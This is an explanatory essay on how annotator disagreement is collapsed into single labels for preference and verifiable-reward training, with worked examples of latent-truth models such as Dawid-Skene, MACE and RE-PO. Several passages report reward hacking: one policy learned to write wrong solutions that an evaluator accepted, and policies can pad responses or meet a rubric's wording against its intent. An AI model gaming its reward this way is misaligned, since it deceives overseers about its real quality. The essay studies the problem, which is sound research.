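# How contested or ambiguous ground truth changes what reinforcement learning learns to exploit

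## Why annotators disagree and how their labels become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its responses to prompts. Some procedure turns each response into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most of these scores are based on labels from people who picked the better of two responses or wrote down the correct answer to a question. This works well where competent people would all give the same label. On many questions they would disagree, but the training data usually still keep a single label. A model trained on these data could learn to collect reward without giving better answers.

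Suppose ten annotators label the same item, and six choose A while four choose B. A and B could be two chatbot responses to one prompt, or two answers to a question such as whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. The item's label distribution is 60 percent A and 40 percent B. If the annotators were all competent and careful, the item is contested.

### How the 6 to 4 split disappears

Researchers call the model in training the policy, since mathematically it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over the responses y that it might give to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators compare pairs of responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a score r, and the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry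 model, ties the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training then rewards the policy for high scores and penalizes it for drifting from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

If all ten votes went into the training data, the best-fitting gap between the two scores for this item alone would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, a mild preference for A. For a unanimous item, the best-fitting gap would grow without limit. Majority voting records both the split item and the unanimous one as "A beats B". With only one annotator per item, the split item has a 60 percent chance of being recorded as a win for A and a 40 percent chance of being recorded as a win for B, and nothing in the record marks it as divided. Major public preference datasets use either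 majority voting or a single annotator per item, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

More careful datasets can also lose the split between annotators, and even turn a near-tie into a firm preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five annotations for each pair of responses, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). It kept the three annotations that agreed most with each other, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators split 3 to 2, with scores of −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2. The average of all five is −0.4, which rounds to a tie, and ties are not used in reward-model training. But the three that agree most average −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the pair enters training with the first response labelled clearly better.

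The team discarded an item if even its three closest annotations were more than two points apart, because they judged that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. These are very different problems, but the team handled them the same way. The earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024) also kept the three annotations that agreed most, and acknowledged that annotators can differ because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding.

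Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need a reward model. Each question comes with a stored answer, and a verifier, meaning whatever decides during training whether a response earns reward, checks the response against it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the response is equivalent to the stored answer and 0 otherwise. For the item above, the stored answer is A. The four votes for B are dropped before training starts, so a response that argues carefully for B gets a reward of 0, just as gibberish would.

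A common algorithm for turning these rewards into changes in the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response i receives an advantage:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A response counts as good if it scores above the average for responses to the same prompt, and the size of the update depends on how unusual its score is within that group. If the policy mirrors the annotators, six of ten sampled responses answer A and four answer B. When the answer key lists A, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each A response gets an advantage of +0.82 and each B response gets −1.22. Training then makes A responses more likely and B responses less likely, exactly as it would if all ten annotators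 had chosen A.

Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. If only one of them is rewarded, the formula gives it an advantage of about 7.9. This is desirable when the response is a real solution, but the advantage is just as large when the reward is undeserved.

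Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator model's answers to questions about each response. Training at first improved the policy's reasoning. Late in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that got a "Yes" from the evaluator. Including the true answer for 1 percent of prompts prevented the collapse. These problems had right answers to check against, so a policy can hack its reward even when nobody disagrees about the ground truth. Contested items add to this problem in ways that depend on why the annotators disagreed.

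### Where disagreement comes from

Some of the four who chose B may have made careless mistakes. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes attention slips from "human label variation", the plausible differences that remain when people give their best judgement. The share of disagreements caused by error varies widely. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examined disagreements over which words in a text name a person, place or organisation, and attributed 10.5 percent of them to annotator error in English, 41.5 percent in Danish and 67.2 percent in Bavarian. The Bavarian sample had only 64 disagreements, and classifying their causes required judgement. For example, assessors attributed disagreements over whether a supermarket's name stands for a place or an organisation to error in Bavarian, but in English the same type would have counted as a change in the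 guidelines.

The question may also leave out something the annotators needed. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier literature, distinguishes instructions that do not settle the label from data that do not contain the answer. Better instructions fix the first problem but not the second, as when a photograph is too blurred to read.

Annotators can also understand the question the same way and still disagree because their values or tastes differ. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and offensive, for which annotators had highlighted the words behind their choice of label. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1 percent had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and the overlap was no lower than among pairs who agreed. This is consistent with annotators seeing the same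 evidence but having different thresholds for calling a post hateful. It doesn't fully rule out mistakes, since someone can highlight the right words and then choose a label carelessly.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts and found that some of the variation in ratings was associated with the raters' traits. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But annotator traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance, or 6.9 percent with their interactions, compared with 27.3 percent for prompt features.

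Annotators also disagree on factual questions that experts have not settled. This kind of disagreement is hard to measure cleanly, partly because experts disagree for many other reasons. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an adjudicator had to resolve a difference between clinical raters on 143 of 500 items about cancer patients' records before those items entered the answer key. The two answers were interchangeable in 39.2 percent of those cases, and the difference did not matter clinically in another 36.4 percent. The disagreement was clinically significant in 8.4 percent, about a dozen cases. Most of these differences were therefore not disputes about medicine, but a strict verifier checking against a single stored answer would still mark many acceptable responses wrong.

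*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of annotator disagreement in the comparisons used for RLHF. The researchers obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). Annotators disagreed on which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the pairs with disagreement and sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings.

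| Heading | Cause | What annotators split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
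| Refusals | Safety | Whether a request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Answering against declining | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Two ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults | How much a fault matters, or whether anyone saw it | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160 percent. Length is the most common single cause in both datasets, and matters of style are far more common causes than faults in the responses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than noise. They also show that ordinary reward models still score pairs that annotators disagree on much like pairs they agree on.

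The shares deserve some caution. The taxonomy was developed from 100 examples from each dataset, and when three of the researchers labelled 50 new examples from each, they agreed only moderately on the causes. Reading a pair afterwards also can't always show why annotators disagreed. If one response is long and the other short, verbosity will look like a sensible reason for a split, even if the annotators had no real preference and chose arbitrarily.

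### Answers invented on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) study that last possibility in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where it means an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to fill in the form. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person gave an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences the annotator constructed in the moment, about content that could fairly be judged in several competing ways. Because these cases were picked for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

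According to the PluriHarms abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so PluriHarms measures inconsistency indirectly, by how much a person's ratings vary within one theme of harm, such as privacy, compared with random sets of their ratings. The researchers split the annotators at the median on this measure, then simulated panels of five and took majority verdicts.

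The appendix reports that 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half does. Only the combined count, 28 prompts or 18.7 percent, comes close to the headline figure, so the first count, about one prompt in nine, seems the better estimate of the filter's effect.

It is also unclear whether the filter removes noise. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to plainly harmful, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones within a theme will show high variance and may count as inconsistent. The consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Filtering therefore drops the more permissive half, and some of the flips may reflect a change in whose values count. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering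 would give a better reward model.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for invented answers more directly. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, but on 200 trials the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91 percent of the time, and some praised specific features of the rejected text. This is strong evidence that people can make up explanations afterwards, but weaker evidence that the choices themselves lacked good reasons, since a person can pick the better of two unfamiliar texts for a good reason and forget a minute later which it was. Some of the explanations did match the original choice.

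### Why the source matters

If A is correct and four annotators chose B through independent mistakes, asking another hundred people makes the majority more reliable, and rewarding A is right. If 60 percent of people prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, asking another hundred only measures that split more precisely. When annotators disagree because the question is underspecified, the remedy is a better question or a response that covers both readings. When they disagree about an unsettled fact, there is a correct answer, but the majority may be wrong about it. When annotators invent a preference, there may be no real preference for the labels to recover.

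*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) formalizes part of this as μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the shared truth about item j, δ_ij is how far annotator i's reading of the item departs from it, and μ_ij is what that annotator believes the label should be. The recorded label is a noisy expression of μ_ij. Slips are part of the noise and differences in values are part of δ_ij, but a single label is not enough to tell whether a slip or a difference in values produced it.

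Agreement statistics do not reveal it either. The usual one is Cohen's kappa, which *C++ Self-Admitted Technical Debt Dataset (CppSATD)* (2025) writes as

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

where p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree and p_c the share on which they would agree by chance. In a smaller set of records from the myeloma study, two raters agreed on 75 percent of 40 questions, and 72.5 percent of the answers were "False". Two people who each say "False" that often would agree by chance on 0.725² + 0.275², or 60 percent of questions, which makes κ about 0.37. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* reports 0.34. Had "True" and "False" been equally common, the same 75 percent would have given 0.50.

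For the 6 to 4 item, the ten annotators form 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on A and 6 agree on B, so 47 percent of pairs agree. If every item in a dataset split this way, half favoring A and half favoring B, chance agreement would be 50 percent and κ would be −0.07. Ten people tossing coins would score about zero, so κ is nearly the same whether annotators hold firm, opposing views or have no view at all.

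A high κ can also mislead, because it depends on what the dataset's makers discarded beforehand. Zhang and colleagues computed a weighted κ of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 using every annotation. After the filtering described above, Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a later set of direct comparisons in the same series, and 0.890 for their own dataset. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because the annotators also answered differently worded questions.

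Asking the same annotators to label the same items again would separate firm judgments from arbitrary choices. It would not reveal that two annotators consistently interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as supportive. Inferring the source of disagreement from the disagreement itself is circular, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out. Researchers take variation as a sign that a task is subjective, then use the task's subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is genuine.

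### Does disagreement itself make a reward easier to game?

Contested items tend to have worse labels, and bad labels can produce bad policies. A harder question is whether disagreement matters even when label quality is held constant. Suppose two sets of training labels are equally good on average, but the faults in the first are random slips, while those in the second are on items where competent annotators disagree. Would a policy trained on the second set push its reward further above its real quality? When annotators disagree over values, real quality has to be measured by something other than the stored label, such as the share of a fresh panel of annotators who find the response acceptable. Without such a measure, nobody can tell whether a policy that always answers A is gaming the reward or serving the majority.

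Disagreement among annotators could plausibly change what a policy learns to exploit. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation among annotators, since a model can learn only the systematic part. Suppose that on many contested pairs, six in ten annotators prefer the longer response. Majority voting then labels the longer response as better in all of those pairs, which turns a mild preference into a consistent rule that a policy can exploit by padding its responses. If the disagreements follow no feature that the policy can detect, the labels on those pairs are closer to noise and should weaken the training signal without biasing it.

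Few studies directly test whether ambiguous ground truth leads to reward hacking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls ambiguity and underspecification the main drivers of one form of it, in which a policy satisfies the wording of a scoring criterion but violates its intent. The survey supports this with case studies, without a controlled comparison. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR-style reasoning makes models worse at predicting how annotators disagree, but that result concerns prediction, not reward hacking. Growing response length, the most natural symptom to look for, is also ambiguous evidence, because the GRPO objective can favour longer responses by itself. *OR Else* (2026) describes this bias and Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to correct it.

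Another of Wu's experiments comes closest to an equal-quality comparison. It reversed 30 percent of the labels in a preference dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing the same number of close calls nearly destroyed it. So, at least for reward models, it matters which labels are wrong as well as how many. But all of those close calls had deliberately reversed labels, which is a worse error than recording a 6 to 4 vote as A, and the experiment did not use the reward models to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

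## Estimating one hidden true label from many annotators

Majority voting gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. A latent-truth model tries to correct this by estimating how reliable each annotator is. It treats every label as a noisy report of one hidden true label, and it works without an answer key because people who are usually right will usually agree with one another. The idea comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response.

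### The Dawid-Skene model

Suppose each item i has a true label that nobody can observe, and a share π_k of items have the true label k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that j answers l when the true label is k. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) sets out this model and works through some extreme annotators. Someone who answers A nine times in ten, whatever the true label, provides no information, so their votes don't affect the model's estimate of the label. When there are only two labels, an annotator who is always wrong provides as much information as a perfect one, because the model can reverse their answers.

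If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave to item i, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

where the last product covers the annotators who labelled item i. The formula sums over k because the true label could be any of them. It multiplies the annotators' probabilities because the model assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one annotator's mistakes have nothing to do with another's.

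Finding the best values of π and θ looks circular. With the true labels in hand, anyone could count each annotator's mistakes, and with the confusion matrices in hand, Bayes' rule would give the true labels. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems. The expectation step holds π and θ fixed and computes the probability that item i has the true label k:

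q_i(k) = π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij)

The maximization step holds these probabilities fixed and recounts:

π_k = average of q_i(k) over all items

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of q_i(k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all items that j labelled)

The vote shares on each item are a convenient first guess at its true label. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can settle on a local maximum that is not the best solution overall.

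### How two votes can beat three

Suppose three annotators with 60 percent accuracy vote A and two with 90 percent accuracy vote B. Each annotator is equally accurate on both labels, and A and B are equally common. The odds of A to B are

(0.6/0.4)³ × (0.1/0.9)² = 3.375/81 = 1/24

so B gets a probability of 96 percent, although A has the majority. A single vote from a 90 percent annotator multiplies the odds by 9, and it would take more than five votes from 60 percent annotators to cancel it.

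The maximization step then uses this result to update the reliability estimates. It counts the item as 0.96 of a correct answer for each person who voted B and 0.04 for each person who voted A. If the same people split the same way on many items, a small early difference between the two groups' estimated accuracy can grow.

The estimate also depends on how common each label is. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose label 1, but the model gives it a probability of only 11 percent, partly because label 1 is the true label for just 20 percent of items. If both labels were equally common, the same votes would give label 1 a probability of 34 percent.

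### What later models add

Dawid and Skene's annotators are equally accurate on every item with the same true label, which is unrealistic when some items are blurred or obscure. GLAD, a model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adds a difficulty for each item:

P(annotator j labels item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_j β_i))

Here α_j is the annotator's ability and 1/β_i is the item's difficulty. On a very difficult item, every annotator's accuracy is close to 50 percent. In the example above, halving β_i would lower the better annotators' accuracy from 90 to 75 percent and the others' from 60 to 55 percent. The probability of B would then fall from 96 to 83 percent.

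In a simulation where half the images were hard to label, GLAD got 4.5 percent of labels wrong, compared with 8.4 percent for Dawid-Skene and 11.2 percent for majority voting. Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78 percent of the photographs, while majority voting's labels matched the experts' on 72 percent, a difference of ten photographs.

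Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, train a classifier at the same time as they estimate the labels. For a yes-or-no question, let p_i be the classifier's probability of "yes" from the item's features alone. Let a_i be the probability of the observed votes if the true answer is "yes", and b_i their probability if it is "no". The estimated probability of "yes" is then

μ_i = a_i p_i / (a_i p_i + b_i (1 − p_i))

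and the next step retrains the classifier on these μ_i. In effect the classifier becomes one more voter, and it can correct the annotators on an item that resembles many others. On mammogram data with five simulated radiologists, the jointly trained classifier ranked a malignant case above a benign one 90.5 percent of the time. The figure was 88.4 percent for a classifier trained after the labels had been estimated separately.

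The classifier's vote isn't independent of the annotators' votes, though. If most annotators share a labeling habit tied to some visible feature of the items, the classifier will learn that habit, and its predictions will then count as further evidence for the labels the habit produces.

MACE, which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) describe in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, is simpler. On each item, annotator j either copies the true label, with probability t_j, or guesses according to a personal habit ξ_j, such as always clicking the first option:

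P(j answers l when the true label is k) = t_j · [1 if l = k, otherwise 0] + (1 − t_j) · ξ_j(l)

Hovy and colleagues admit that real annotators who try can still fail, but they assume otherwise to keep the model small enough to fit. The model therefore treats every departure from the true label as a guess, even when the annotator thought hard and reached a different answer. With two labels and guesses split evenly between them, an accuracy of 60 percent corresponds to t_j = 0.2, so the model would treat the annotator as guessing on four items out of five.

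For preference data, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, add a reliability η_j to the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B:

P(j prefers A to B) = η_j · P(A beats B) + (1 − η_j) · P(B beats A)

An annotator with η_j = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0.5 the annotator's votes have no effect on the estimate, and below 0.5 the model reverses them. Chen and colleagues present this reversal as a way to recover useful information from people who are malicious or have misunderstood the task. The model would also reverse the votes of someone who prefers short answers in a pool of people who prefer long ones.

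### How much they improve on majority voting

On real data the gains are usually small. Hovy and colleagues compared methods on three public datasets that also had expert labels. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, MACE was 93 percent accurate and majority voting 90 percent. For the order of events, the figures were 94 and 93 percent, and for word senses both methods reached 99 percent. Two models more complicated than MACE, including one that accounted for item difficulty, did no better where results were available. Dropping uncertain items helped more, with a version of MACE reaching 96 and 97 percent on the first two datasets after the least certain tenth of items was removed.

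*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on the same three datasets and on 5,892 items from an online annotation game. Models that distinguish between annotators generally did better than those that don't, but the ones that estimate each annotator separately could overfit when they had little data per annotator. Half of the game's players had labelled 13 items or fewer, while a confusion matrix for four possible labels has 12 free entries to estimate. Hierarchical models reduce this problem by pulling each annotator's estimates toward the group average.

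All these accuracy figures rely on an expert key, so they measure how well a model recovers the single answer experts supplied. Because experts also disagree, Paun and colleagues also tested how well each model predicts annotations it has not seen. This test is fairer for contested items because it rewards a model for anticipating disagreement.

### When both readings are legitimate

In a hypothetical pool of 100 annotators who judge which of two responses is more helpful, eighty take "helpful" to mean supportive and twenty take it to mean informative. The two readings favor different responses on 40 percent of the items. The eighty make mistakes applying their reading on one item in ten, and the twenty make none.

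If the inferred true labels follow the larger group, the model estimates the accuracy of the eighty at 90 percent and that of the twenty at 60 percent, because the twenty match the inferred labels only where the two readings agree. Suppose three of the twenty and two of the eighty label the same item, where the informative response is A and the supportive one is B. The vote is 3 to 2 for A, but the model gives B a probability of 96 percent. The model rates the most careful people in the pool as the least reliable, and MACE would estimate that they guess most of the time.

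The 96 percent is useful as a prediction of what most of the pool would choose, and B is a better prediction of that than the majority of these five votes. But the model defines it as the probability that B is the correct label, and on this item two groups of competent people have correctly answered two different questions. If the readings clashed on more than half of the items, the twenty would fall below 50 percent accuracy, and the model would count their votes for A as evidence for B.

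The assumption of independent errors fails here as well. Two careless annotators who are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of each other, would agree on 52 percent of items, but any two of the twenty agree on every item. This strongly suggests that they share a reading, but Dawid-Skene has no parameter for a shared reading.

Shared mistakes can also make the model overconfident when there is one true label. If the two B voters had the same blind spot, their votes would amount to one, the odds would be 3.375/9, and the probability of B would drop from 96 to 73 percent. AI judges that share mistakes cause the same problem. Raykar and colleagues concede that independence does not hold in general, since nearly every radiologist recognizes an advanced cancer. They also note that some radiologists are better at spotting particular kinds of tumor.

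Passonneau and Carpenter fit such a model to crowd workers' judgments of which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used. The data covered 45 common words, with about 1,000 sentences for most words and up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained annotators had reached a chance-corrected agreement below 0.50 on 20 of the words. Yet for 42 of the words, the model gave 80 percent of its inferred labels a probability above 99 percent.

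Much of that confidence may be deserved, because 25 votes contain far more information than one or two, but the noun "date" may be an exception. In 17 percent of its sentences, the trained annotator chose one sense and the largest group of crowd workers chose another. WordNet, the dictionary database that supplied the senses, later dropped one of those two, apparently because its editors did not think the distinction worth keeping. The model assigned at least 99 percent probability to a single sense in 97 percent of the sentences with "date", so it must have done so in most of the disputed ones.

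### Does a low reliability score mean carelessness?

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, checked reliability scores against annotators already known to be spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered still contained the spammers' answers and had several people answer each question. In one, 123 people rated harmful language, and earlier quality checks had identified 19 of them as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers, about their experience of crowd work. The researchers ranked the annotators by MACE's reliability score and by other measures, then removed those at the bottom.

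In the harmful-language data, MACE identified spammers most accurately when it removed only 2 to 4 percent of annotators. In the survey, no method, including MACE, beat removing nobody. Most spammers gave answers that looked statistically like everyone else's. The ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than those of honest annotators. As the methods removed more people, they discarded honest dissenters, and the average labels moved away from the honest annotators' average.

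Hovy and colleagues designed MACE to weight people's votes. Removing people altogether is a cruder use of it, but both uses rely on the same reliability scores. The survey result is also to be expected from the model's assumptions. MACE assumes that each question has one true answer, so it produced reliability scores even though people were reporting their own experiences and had no shared true answer.

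### Difficulty, groups and several truths

One response is to attribute disagreement to the item instead of the annotator. GLAD does this with a difficulty term, so a split vote on a difficult item lowers an annotator's reliability score less. This helps protect annotators in the minority, but it treats a contested item as one where people are close to guessing. That description is wrong if the same people would split the same way every time they saw the item.

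CrowdTruth, a set of quality measures that Fleisig and colleagues also tested, likewise penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items. It still scores annotators by their agreement with others, and it removed more variety from the labels than any other method in the test.

Another reply is that reliability depends on the combination of annotator and item. Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan, in *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, criticize earlier methods for being unable to model such interactions. GLAD multiplies one ability per annotator by one difficulty per item, so an annotator who is better than a colleague on one item is better on all of them. With several traits per annotator and several matching features per item, a model could represent someone who is reliable on medical questions and unreliable on legal ones, though it would still assume that each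 item has only one true label.

A more radical change gives each group of annotators its own true label. In the example above, suppose the model knows which group each annotator belongs to, and each annotator labels their own group's reading correctly 90 percent of the time. The three votes for A then give odds of 729 to 1 that A is the true label for the informative reading, and the two votes for B give odds of 81 to 1 that B is the true label for the supportive reading. The two groups' votes no longer conflict, so they give no reason to rate any annotator as unreliable.

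Grouping annotators by demographics may not help much, since their traits explained little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings. Inferring groups from the votes requires many annotators who have labelled the same items, which preference datasets may not provide. It also requires a limit on the number of groups, because with enough groups, every labelling mistake would count as some group's true label.

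Separating mistakes from real differences may therefore require evidence beyond the labels. Fleisig and colleagues point to VariErr, a way of collecting annotations that is meant to distinguish errors from plausible variation. They themselves study how reliable each annotator is overall.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat conflicting labels as a problem of collective choice. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into a compromise, using principles such as fairness to judge voting rules. On this view, the dataset's makers would choose and defend a voting rule for the helpfulness item. The result might still be a single label, but it would be a decision, and there would be no reason to call the annotators on the losing side inaccurate.

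### Reliability estimates inside preference training

Latent-truth models have since moved from preparing datasets into the training of language models. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines an EM procedure with direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods. DPO trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It infers the policy's preference between two responses by comparing how much training has changed the probability of each.

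Let p be the policy's implied probability that the recorded winner really is better, and let η_j be the reliability of the annotator who recorded it. RE-PO first computes how likely the label is to be correct:

w = p η_j / (p η_j + (1 − p)(1 − η_j))

It then trains the policy on a weighted mixture of the recorded label and its opposite:

loss = −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

Finally, it moves η_j toward the average w of that annotator's labels in the current batch. This is the same structure as the crowd version of Bradley-Terry, except that the estimate of which response is better now comes from the policy being trained.

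In ordinary DPO, the push toward the recorded winner is proportional to 1 − p, and in RE-PO it is proportional to w − p. For any annotator with η_j above 0.5, w is larger than p, so the label always pulls the policy toward the recorded winner, though sometimes very weakly. Cao and colleagues write that a w near zero reverses the direction of training, but the formula implies that this doesn't happen for these annotators.

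| Policy's probability that the recorded winner is better (p) | Push in DPO (1 − p) | Push with RE-PO when η_j = 0.9 (w − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Ordinary DPO learns most from labels that contradict the policy, whereas RE-PO gives almost no weight to the labels that contradict it most. This is sensible if those labels are mistakes. But if they express a considered minority preference, or if the policy started with a flaw that annotators were trying to correct, RE-PO discounts the labels that are most useful for training. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability when the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences, and they acknowledge that it could go wrong if the starting model is badly misaligned.

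The RE-PO experiments used the MultiPref comparisons, which identify all 227 annotators, so each could have a separate η_j. AlpacaEval 2 then used an AI judge to compare each model's responses with reference responses. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7 percent with DPO to 41.1 percent with RE-PO for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8 to 31.8 percent for Mistral-7B. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, the gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points.

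The size of the gain may depend on tuning. In an experiment with Mistral-7B on a different dataset, the best settings raised the same measure from 28.5 to 35.5 percent, while the other settings raised it to between 30.1 and 33.4 percent.

Most MultiPref annotators ended up with reliabilities near 1, but a minority ended up much lower. This low group appeared with both models and with starting values of η between 0.80 and 0.99. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy, but also explain that low scores go to people whose labels are systematically inconsistent with the policy's developing preferences. That could describe a careless annotator or one with different tastes.

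Other experiments in the same work support the first interpretation only indirectly. When the researchers corrupted labels at random, RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the true error rate, but random corruption resembles carelessness, not a difference in taste. The researchers also show two labels with very low w that look plainly wrong. In one, the recorded winner answers a classification question and then rambles through a series of problems nobody asked about. Both examples come from a different dataset, where RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one annotator.

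Taste may play a part. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement in MultiPref to individual preference, often about length. If the policy leans toward long responses, an annotator who consistently prefers short ones will count for less in the estimated label.

The higher win rates don't show whether careless labels or a minority's preferences were dropped, because the AI judge has its own preferences and dropping either could raise the score. It would help to check how often low-scoring annotators agree with each other against the inferred label. Frequent agreement would suggest a shared preference. Infrequent agreement would be harder to interpret, since people can differ from the majority in individual ways, and then only asking them to label the same pairs again would help.

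### What reaches the policy

A latent-truth model can output the whole posterior (the probability of each label given the votes) or only the most probable label. Raykar and colleagues train on the posterior. For software that accepts only single labels, they suggest representing a 0.8 probability that the label is 1 with eight copies of the item labelled 1 and two labelled 0. Passonneau and Carpenter recommend keeping the probabilities so that users can give uncertain items less weight or leave them out.

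For the item with three votes for A and two for B, the choice matters less than one might expect. The best-fitting gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores would be 0.41 in favor of A with the raw votes, but ln 24, or 3.18, in favor of B with the posterior, almost eight times as large. With only the top label, the gap would favor B and grow without limit. An answer key for RLVR would list B, and a filter that removes low-confidence items would probably keep this one because the posterior probability of B is 96 percent.

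The posterior describes uncertainty about which label is true, and that uncertainty disappears as votes accumulate. Ten times as many votes from equally reliable people, still split 60 to 40, would raise the odds for B from 24 to 1 to about 63 trillion to 1. A policy can learn about that split only if training uses the vote shares themselves as soft labels.

In the pool of 100 annotators, the inferred labels would also match the larger group's reading more consistently than majority votes do. Suppose five people drawn at random from the pool label each item on which the two readings clash. Majority voting would mark the supportive response as better on about 86 percent of these items, while Dawid-Skene, with accuracies of 90 and 60 percent, would do so on about 96 percent. If the larger group's reading is the one that matters, this is an improvement. But reward would now almost always follow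 supportiveness on these items, and a policy might learn to add reassurance whether or not the reader needs it. No experiment described here tests this, because RE-PO was evaluated with DPO and related methods, which train on fixed comparisons, and not with reinforcement learning against a reward.

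## What reinforcement learning does with a single answer on a split question

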